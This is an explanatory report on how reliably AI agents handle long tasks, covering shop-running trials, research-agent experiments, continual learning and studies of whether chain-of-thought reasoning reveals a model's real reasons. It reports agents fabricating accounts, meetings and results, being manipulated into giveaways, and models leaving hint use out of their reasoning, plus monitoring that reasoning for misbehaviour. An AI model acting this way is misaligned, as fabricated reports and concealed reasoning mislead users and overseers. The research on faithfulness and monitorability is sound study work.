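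The exact percentages deserve little weight. All eight are multiples of 1/27, which suggests only 27 attempts at each length. In the web and operating-system tests, choosing tasks that GPT-5-mini had just completed would also include some it completed by luck, which makes the later decline look larger. Wang and colleagues conclude that more powerful models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but a test of two 2025 models can't establish that. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that success on each part of a task poorly predicts success on the whole.

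### Losing the place in a long document

HORIZON's longer tasks require planning as well as persistence. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) removed the need for planning in *Staying on Task*. They gave models a long list of simple operations, such as adding numbers, sorting short lists of codes or looking up words, and asked for the result of every line. They separately varied the total length, the difficulty of each operation, and the input format, with lines numbered in order, numbered but shuffled, or unnumbered. Seven models with publicly available weights each processed 1,440 documents.

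Increasing the combined input and output from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens reduced average accuracy by 62.8%. Harder operations reduced it by 39.9%, and changes of format by 36.5%. These figures can't be used to rank the three causes because the changes weren't equal in size. Length increased 32-fold, while a sum, for example, grew only from 2 numbers to 16.

The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 90.9% of lines correct at the shortest length and 55.4% at the longest. At the longest length, it still completed 17.1% of documents without any error, because its errors were concentrated in certain tasks. It got 96.1% on arithmetic and 26.2% on rearranging tables. If the errors had been spread evenly over hundreds of lines, it would have completed practically no documents without an error.

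Removing the line numbers lowered accuracy by about two-thirds on sorting and lookup. Models did better with numbered lines in shuffled order than with unnumbered lines in the right order. In the sorting task, they often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong codes, so they could still sort but had lost their place in the input. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because one missing line in an unnumbered document makes every later answer count as misplaced.

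Willette and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could and provided no tools. An agent that can run code would do most of this work with a short program. The results apply more to cases where a model has to read and copy a long record itself, as an agent does when it relies on the history of its own run.

### What longer reliable work would require

An agent has to find its errors while there is still time to repair them. Leading models struggle to find errors even in finished runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to identify the first mistake in failed runs, and the best score was 26.8% in software repair and 32.3% in command-line work. Judging whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but GPT-5.5 raised many false alarms on software runs and Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais,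 2026), a survey of agent failures, describes a similar problem in a study of ten agents. Producing more attempts didn't reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had worked. Scout's results suggest that training can improve this skill, though Scout chose among finished runs and did not interrupt an agent mid-run. Where good automatic tests exist, they are a simpler way to catch errors.

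Longer runs also need memory outside the model's immediate input. A larger input limit isn't enough, according to research that Albayaydh and colleagues review. Web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks appeared within a long history, even though the relevant information was still there. They lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressing its history almost tripled its score. The effect of memory limits varies by model. Wang and colleagues' AI judge attributed 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures to memory limits, compared with 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

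Checkpoints, or saved copies of the work so far, reduce the work lost to an error. In the 100-step task with 99% success per step, an agent that starts again after every failed run needs an average of 1/0.366 = 2.7 full runs, or about 273 steps. If it saves its work after every ten steps and repeats only a block that fails, it needs about 111 steps, assuming that a check at the end of each block finds every error. Willette and colleagues recommend saving output in numbered chunks. Their results support the numbering, but they did not test the saving. A saved copy would also have allowed the deleted experiment to be restored, but a checkpoint can't undo an action such as sending an email.

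The case for training agents on long tasks is less direct. HORIZON suggests that training on parts of a task won't be enough, but none of these three studies trained an agent on longer work. Scout comes closest, since it learned from complete runs and then found mistakes better than much larger models. Reinforcement learning is difficult on long tasks because every attempt in a group can fail. At 99% success per step with no repairs, an agent would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers could start with 100-step tasks and lengthen them as the error rate falls.

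Even when some attempts succeed, a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Suppose an agent makes a fatal error at step 400 of a 1,000-step run. GRPO, DeepSeek-R1's training method, then makes all the steps in that run less likely, including the 399 sound ones before the error. The sound steps should become likely again over enough runs, but the longer the run, the harder it is to isolate the step that mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

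Rahman and colleagues met a version of it when they trained Scout. A reward only for labelling every step of a run correctly would almost always have been zero. They tried partial credit, but averaging Scout's accuracy on correct and incorrect steps would have given 0.5 to a model that called every step correct and caught nothing. For failed runs they settled on

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × v,

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, R_i is the share of mistakes it catches, and v is 1 if its verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. Calling every step correct now earns nothing. If a run has 27 correct steps and 3 mistakes, and Scout gets 24 and 2 of them right, it earns 0.7 × 0.89 × 0.67 + 0.3 ≈ 0.71.

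Rahman and colleagues propose using such a verifier to reward an agent's individual steps, so the agent would find out much sooner what it had done wrong. They have not trained an agent this way. The verifier would still make mistakes, and an agent could learn to exploit them, as with AI essay graders.

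## Running a shop and doing research: two trials of open-ended work

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. In summer 2026 a team based mainly at Princeton University gave Claude agents two research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected what the agents wrote. Neither job came with a list of steps or an automatic check on each decision, so both were closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks.

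### What Claude controlled in the shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Anthropic nicknamed it Claudius, told it to make a profit, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, though the agent did not know that the two were the same company.

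Claudius could search the web, send emails, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had tools for keeping notes, such as its cash balance, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also started a pre-order service at a customer's suggestion and refused requests for harmful goods. Its pricing was much worse. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. After one employee jokingly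 asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

Staff also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who, as one of them pointed out, made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

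Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. It described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, then claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. This stopped on 1 April, after Claudius wrote in its notes that Anthropic's security team had met with it and explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. The false entry shows that an agent using notes as memory can easily record events that never happened.

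### Better models, better tools and a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December 2025, during a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic had not trained either model to run a shop, but it had given Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before placing an order.

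One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compared this to bureaucracy, in which procedures preserve what an organisation has learned from its mistakes. Here, people had learned the lesson and written it into the agent's instructions.

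A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The two agents sometimes spent all night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic noted that they ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a problem for any plan to have one copy of a model supervise another.

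Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement. Its staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Claudius was still easy to fool when they tried something new. Claudius and the chief executive were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Later, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* ran the system in their newsroom and manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock.

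### A boutique and a café in 2026

Andon Labs then tried full-sized businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and supervised two employees in a shop leased for three years at $7,500 a month. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It chose the stock and interior design and hired the staff, but people signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute.

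Four months later the shop was down $62,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a *New York Times* report, says that Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Luna also offered to send an employee an advance on her pay through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. Claudius had made nearly the same mistake more than a year earlier. One employee said of Luna: "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." The shop was still losing money in September.

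Andon Labs also put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. The agent arranged electricity, internet access and an outdoor seating permit. But within about a month it had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the strange orders occurred because the agent lost track of earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window.

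The losses are weak evidence. New shops have set-up costs, and no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, four months' rent would account for $30,000 of the $62,000. Andon Labs had also said it did not expect the boutique to make much money. The mistakes are more informative. In the office shop, most of the losses on individual sales stopped once the agent could see its costs and had to check its prices. Forgetfulness and excessive leniency appeared again in 2026 with newer models, although none of the three trials used the strongest models of late 2026.

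### Agents with a research question and six days

To grade research fairly when no program can mark it, the Princeton team introduced the "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or recall them from training, and the graders have already spent months on the problem. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted.

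The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights. The other was about building a detector for when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. The detector had to ignore harmless changes in the data.

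Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for specialised chips, its own computer and full web access. The deadline was five days, and the team later added a sixth. Each agent could hand work to other agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they did none of the research or programming. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

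The agents also reported their results honestly. On five occasions a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

The personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers objected to what the agents did after coming up with their first ideas, but not to the ideas themselves, which resembled the reviewers' own early approaches.

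The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that access to the model's internal workings gives a detector no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because a few failed attempts can't show that no method would work. The agent proposed a simpler detector instead, which scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real changes, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

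The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, an author of the original personality paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand", and the five traits it studied looked hand-picked. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

Neither agent ran out of money. One spent just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance through fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They never started over, although they could have given the problem to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.

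Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, in case OpenClaw had held Claude back. This time the software sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for its main experiments or writing. It improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues report no scores from the original authors for this run, so the assessment appears to be the team's own.

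### How much two rejections can prove

Two failures are weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Before the experiment, the surveyed collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance, both would fail 0.7² = 49% of the time, so the result is unsurprising even on that forecast. An agent that succeeded on 78% of such questions would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The GPT-5.6 Sol run adds less evidence than a third question would, because it reused one of the first two.

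The trial also didn't give another human team the same question and six days for comparison. The original authors took months and used far more computing time. The graders knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected the design and the interpretation. They have released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check them.

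The logs are better evidence than the two scores. An agent that stops exploring after five hours with most of its money unspent has made a visible mistake, however a reviewer rates the final paper. Both main runs and the two earlier pilot runs showed the same kind of mistake. But this evidence covers only these agents on two questions, and much useful AI research may be less open-ended.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

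On 6 September 2026, about a month after the Princeton team released its results, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was relying on its own metrics. The definition gives no success rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the system has to finish a task to qualify.

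Agents still often needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This figure includes any intervention, whether a brief clarification or help for an agent that was stuck. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

The announcement is compatible with the Princeton results because OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, work that the Claude agents did badly. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. Agents were much more useful for technical problems, and one team stopped holding office hours to help researchers with their experiments because so few people came. OpenAI's next, more demanding goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as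 a system that could set its own research questions.

### Why a model does not learn from its work

An employee who gave away too many discounts in March would probably remember it in April. Claudius had only its notes. Every answer from a language model is a calculation

y = f(x, w),

where x is the text it receives and w stands for its weights. Training changes w. When someone uses the finished model, the computer reads w without changing it, so a conversation leaves no trace in the model once it is over. Companies have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. The same weights serve many customers, and a change learned from one of them could expose private information or spread a mistake to everyone else. The company would also have to repeat its safety tests after each change.

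Notes and long contexts change the model's input. They work well for facts such as a supplier's address or last week's bread order, and a larger context window might have kept the agent at the Stockholm café from ordering so many rubber gloves. They are less reliable for habits, because the agent has to write down the right lesson, find it at the right moment and then act on it. Claudius failed at the last step when it brought back the discounts. The research agents acknowledged their instructions about how long to explore and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to the harness, which compresses the record of a long run and can lose details.

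Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Epoch AI let leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, keep notes on what they learned from a complex board game. After 30 attempts they played no better. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games helped it much more, but those games are short and their rules are simple enough to write down.

The alternative is to change w after release. Developers can fine-tune the model by collecting examples of good decisions and training it further on them. UK AISI also points to Self-Adapting Language Models, a technique that lets a model adjust its own weights in response to new information. The institute would count use of this technique outside laboratory demonstrations as a sign of progress towards continual learning.

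New training can make a model worse at what it has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1. It correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Developers then train it on one new example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is 0, changing w₂ doesn't affect the error, so training leaves w₂ alone and raises w₁ to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one is 3 + 1 = 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer to both, and training would have found them if the developers had kept the old example in the training data.

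A large model has far more weights, but its skills still share many of them. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, which takes more computation as the model learns more. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small additional set for each customer. This protects the original skills, though later training can still overwrite what earlier training stored in the additional set.

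Updating Claudius's weights based on its experience in the shop would also require choosing which experiences it should learn from. Many of its customers were trying to trick it, and they seemed pleased when it gave things away. Rewarding customer satisfaction in training would have made the discounting worse. Profit is a better signal, but it arrives late and depends on many decisions.

### Judging which results matter

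Research judgement includes choosing a question worth answering and noticing when a result is uninteresting or wrong. The agents were quite good at finding errors in their own statistics. In the detector project, a test on a second model seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent rechecked the numbers and found a mistake. The agents were much worse at deciding what a failed experiment meant.

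A small experiment often misses an effect that is really there. Let p be the probability, before the test, that an idea works. Let s be the chance that the test detects it if it does, and f the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a failed test, the probability that the idea works is

p(1 − s)/[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the test is so small that it has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, a failure lowers the probability that the idea is right from 50% to 42%, which is hardly a reason to give up. With a larger test that has a 90% chance of detecting the effect, a failure lowers it to about 10%. The agents treated weak tests as if they were strong ones. They also began with their most ambitious idea and worked down, so each time they rejected an idea too hastily, they moved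 on to a less interesting one.

The AI reviewers found many of the serious faults but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents gave all the faults similar weight. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

### New methods, or better models and harnesses

The 2026 trials give some support to the experts who told UK AISI that AGI requires continual learning. The shop and research agents could store information but still forgot or ignored it. The research agents also left money and time unused, so a larger budget would probably not have helped them. After the pilot runs, the Princeton team asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, one of the faults it was supposed to correct.

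Some evidence also supports the view that scale and better harnesses will be enough. The office shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks without any new learning method. Memory features alone greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3. More reasoning also helped in the research trial, where the pilot runs had none and produced poorer literature reviews and much worse writing. Agents' success rates inside OpenAI rose during the year. The Princeton team could not test Fable 5, the strongest model available at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. The team plans to repeat the work with newer models.

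Most of these successes came after people had already identified the problem or defined the task. Anthropic's staff noticed that Claudius was quoting prices without research and wrote the rule that stopped it. Levent Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis that Claude then helped to carry out. People can build judgement they already have into a harness, but someone has to keep adding to it as new situations come up.

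Developers may be able to train research judgement with existing methods if they can build a grader that recognises good research. Kirgis and colleagues think AI reviewers might be able to do this, because they consistently rejected the agents' weak drafts. But the team had no good papers from the agents for comparison, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The next step would be to test whether the reviewers can tell strong papers from weak ones.

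Continual learning needs a longer test. Andon Labs intends to keep its boutique open for the full three years of the lease. If it left the model and tools unchanged for one of those years, and the agent managed the shop better at the end of that year than at the start, that would be good evidence that keeping notes can substitute for updating a model's weights. If the shop improves only when Andon Labs installs a new model or adds a rule, people are still doing most of the learning.

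## The hint experiments: does written reasoning give the real reasons?

A chain of thought looks like a record of how a model reached its answer. Researchers test whether it is one by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

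Researchers count only the questions on which the answer switched to the hinted option. If a model switches on 200 of 1,000 questions and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, its faithfulness score is 50/200, or 25%.

Some of the 200 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Switches to the other options show roughly how often this happens. With four options, a model that abandons its first answer can move to the hinted option or to either of two others. Suppose it moved to those two 40 times in total, or 20 times each. About 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were then probably chance too. If the reasoning never mentions the hint in those 20 cases, the corrected score is

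50/(200 − 20) ≈ 28%.

The correction is small here because the hint worked often. If a weak hint were followed by only 30 switches, 20 of them due to chance, and the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 5 of the 30, the correction would raise the score from 17% to 50%.

### Results up to 2025

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known early studies. In one, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right answer to every example question was in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on the real question too. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and they defended the wrong answers in detail without mentioning the pattern.

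Anthropic's 2025 study used six kinds of hint and two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. As Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me*, the study also found that reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so a long and careful-looking explanation was not evidence of a complete one.

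### Twelve open-weight models in 2026

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. They ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, from general academic subjects to graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer.

Five of the hints were sentences or tags in the prompt, and they produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

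| What the hint claimed | Switches | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An illicitly obtained answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

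Models acknowledged hints about cheating more often than hints that appealed to authority or to their own past answers. This may be because a stolen answer key is unusual in an exam question, while deferring to an expert is too ordinary to seem worth mentioning.

The differences between models were just as large, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

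Scores from different studies aren't comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the company hosting the model may have updated it, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The choice of judge greatly affects the scores, even within one study. Young also tried searching the reasoning for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This raised the overall score to 82.6%, and the score for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. If a model notes that a professor favours C and then gives an unrelated argument for C, whether it has given the real reason is partly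 a matter of definition.

Young treats every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. Each hint had 12 × 498 = 5,976 chances to work. If models moved to the hinted option by chance 2% of the time, that would account for about 120 switches. Excluding them would hardly affect the result for the stolen answer key, but it would raise the score for the earlier-conversation hint from 35.5% to about 44%. The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to position A, produced only 186 switches, so chance could explain most of them.

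### Mentions that do not reach the final answer

Most people read only a model's final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where models had followed one:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---:|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
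| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme case. Its reasoning contained such words 93% of the time, but none of its 819 final answers did. Qwen3.5-27B dropped them in only 19.6% of cases.

The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The search terms included "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which often turn up in ordinary reasoning, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer. A very short answer also leaves out most of the other reasons, so leaving out the hint isn't necessarily concealment. But someone who saw only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

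Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 leading models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, but when Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. The 20.7% figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it is not comparable with Young's.

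Mehta concludes that the models noticed the hints and chose not to report them. However, the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it by rereading the question. Models' reports of hints were also unreliable. When Mehta told the models in advance to report any hints, they did so every time in the main experiment, but they also reported a hint 68.2% of the time in a control test that had none.

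### Is an omission a false explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not by itself explain what the model did. They say an explanation can leave out some internal computations, but the answer must depend on the written steps, and the steps must include every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but accept that an accurate account of a mistaken process would contain the mistake.

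One of their examples is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, which has a hypotenuse of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt contains the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. Or it may miscalculate the hypotenuse as 16, then use 13 in the final sum and get the right answer. The written steps lead to 33, so the model must have done some of the work without writing it down.

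Barez and colleagues think the problem is built into how these models compute. A network runs many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of text. To find √144, a model may recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and calculate the root at the same time. If someone deletes one of these methods from the written reasoning, the other may still produce 12. For the same reason, a model's account of how it added two numbers can differ from its internal computation.

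They also reviewed 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025, and found that 217 made claims that depend on the reasoning being faithful. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did. GPT-4o classified the papers, and the counts vary with the method. An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), for example, reported 244.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava replied that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a complicated process leaves things out, but what remains may still be accurate. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of answer switches. They then tested those apparently unfaithful cases further.

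In one test, researchers replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and the highest rate was 60%. In another test, they changed a model's weights so that it unlearned one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

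Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question to see whether the model would eventually mention the hint. With the professor hint, the small model gemma-3-4b-it had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They interpret this as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning every time, even when the model doesn't mention it.

The increase is weaker evidence than it seems. If each attempt independently has a chance r of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

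1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With r = 13% and k = 16, this is 89%, so a model that mentioned the hint at random about one time in eight would give the same result. The other two hints, data tags and black squares marking an answer, showed almost no increase in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava think this contrast supports their interpretation, but a mention rate close to zero would also produce almost no increase.

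Their best evidence comes from swapping the reasoning between the two versions of a question. In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer a 10% probability, given the original question and its original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 30%, so the hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points. Keeping the original question but using the reasoning the model wrote under the hint raises the probability from 10% to 50%, so the effect through the reasoning is 40 points. In the real tests of the professor hint, the effect through the reasoning was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

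The written reasoning therefore had some effect on the answers, but it can still leave out the real reason for them. A hint may lead a model to write an argument for C that never mentions the hint, and that argument may then lead the model to choose C.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the model they used detected mentions poorly. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real (its precision), and it found only 31% of the real mentions (its recall). They repeated the first two tests using only cases with no hint-related words, and their conclusions held. Barez and colleagues now accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

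Much of the dispute is about what "faithful" should mean. Many chains of thought that omit the hint are faithful if the stated steps only need to have played a part in the answer, but not if a reader must be able to learn from them what decided it. Under either definition, a patient whose diagnosis depended on a stray remark in her file needs to know about the remark.

### Which steps change the answer

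Hint tests look for one planted cause. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of every step in a chain of thought. They stopped the model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from that point, and recorded how often it reached its original final answer. The importance of step t is

Aₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁,

where Vₜ is the share of continuations that reach that answer after step t, and Vₜ₋₁ is the share before it.

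In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important. The first said that it might have made an error in the setup, and the share didn't change. The second, which came later, said that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led the model to a wrong sign, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%.

Only 1.8% of steps in solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. Even the best model scored about a ninth of what was possible given the noise in the measurements.

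Models trained for the task did much better on solutions with wrong answers. When they picked the most important 0.5% of steps in these solutions, 55–60% of their choices were right, close to the limit set by noise. On solutions with correct answers, only 8–16% were right, although the limit was 72%. A step that introduces a blunder is apparently easier to recognise than the step that solves the problem. No people judged the steps, and the solutions came from small models, so mathematicians reading a stronger model's work might do better.

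Du and colleagues also gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts, with and without a hint about who was to blame. At least one reasoning step clearly affected the verdict in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% of responses with it. The hint had usually settled the verdict before the reasoning began, so most of the steps could have no effect on it, even in a response that mentioned the hint.

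A step can score zero even if it was necessary. If a model always calculates the hypotenuse correctly, writing it down won't change the model's chance of getting the perimeter right, even though the model needs that number.

### Reasoning that reveals misbehaviour

A chain of thought can be a poor explanation and still help developers catch a model misbehaving, because one sentence, such as a plan to fake a test result, may be enough to reveal it. Researchers use the word "monitorability" for how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

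METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that whether the reasoning is informative matters more for safety than whether it is complete. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, which a model uses for tasks that take memory or planning. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it may have to write out its working to decipher a clue that takes several steps.

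METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* describes a test of this idea, using clues to questions that the models could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that use. This is encouraging for detecting complicated schemes, but monitoring offers much less protection against misconduct that takes no planning, such as marking down job applicants because of their names.

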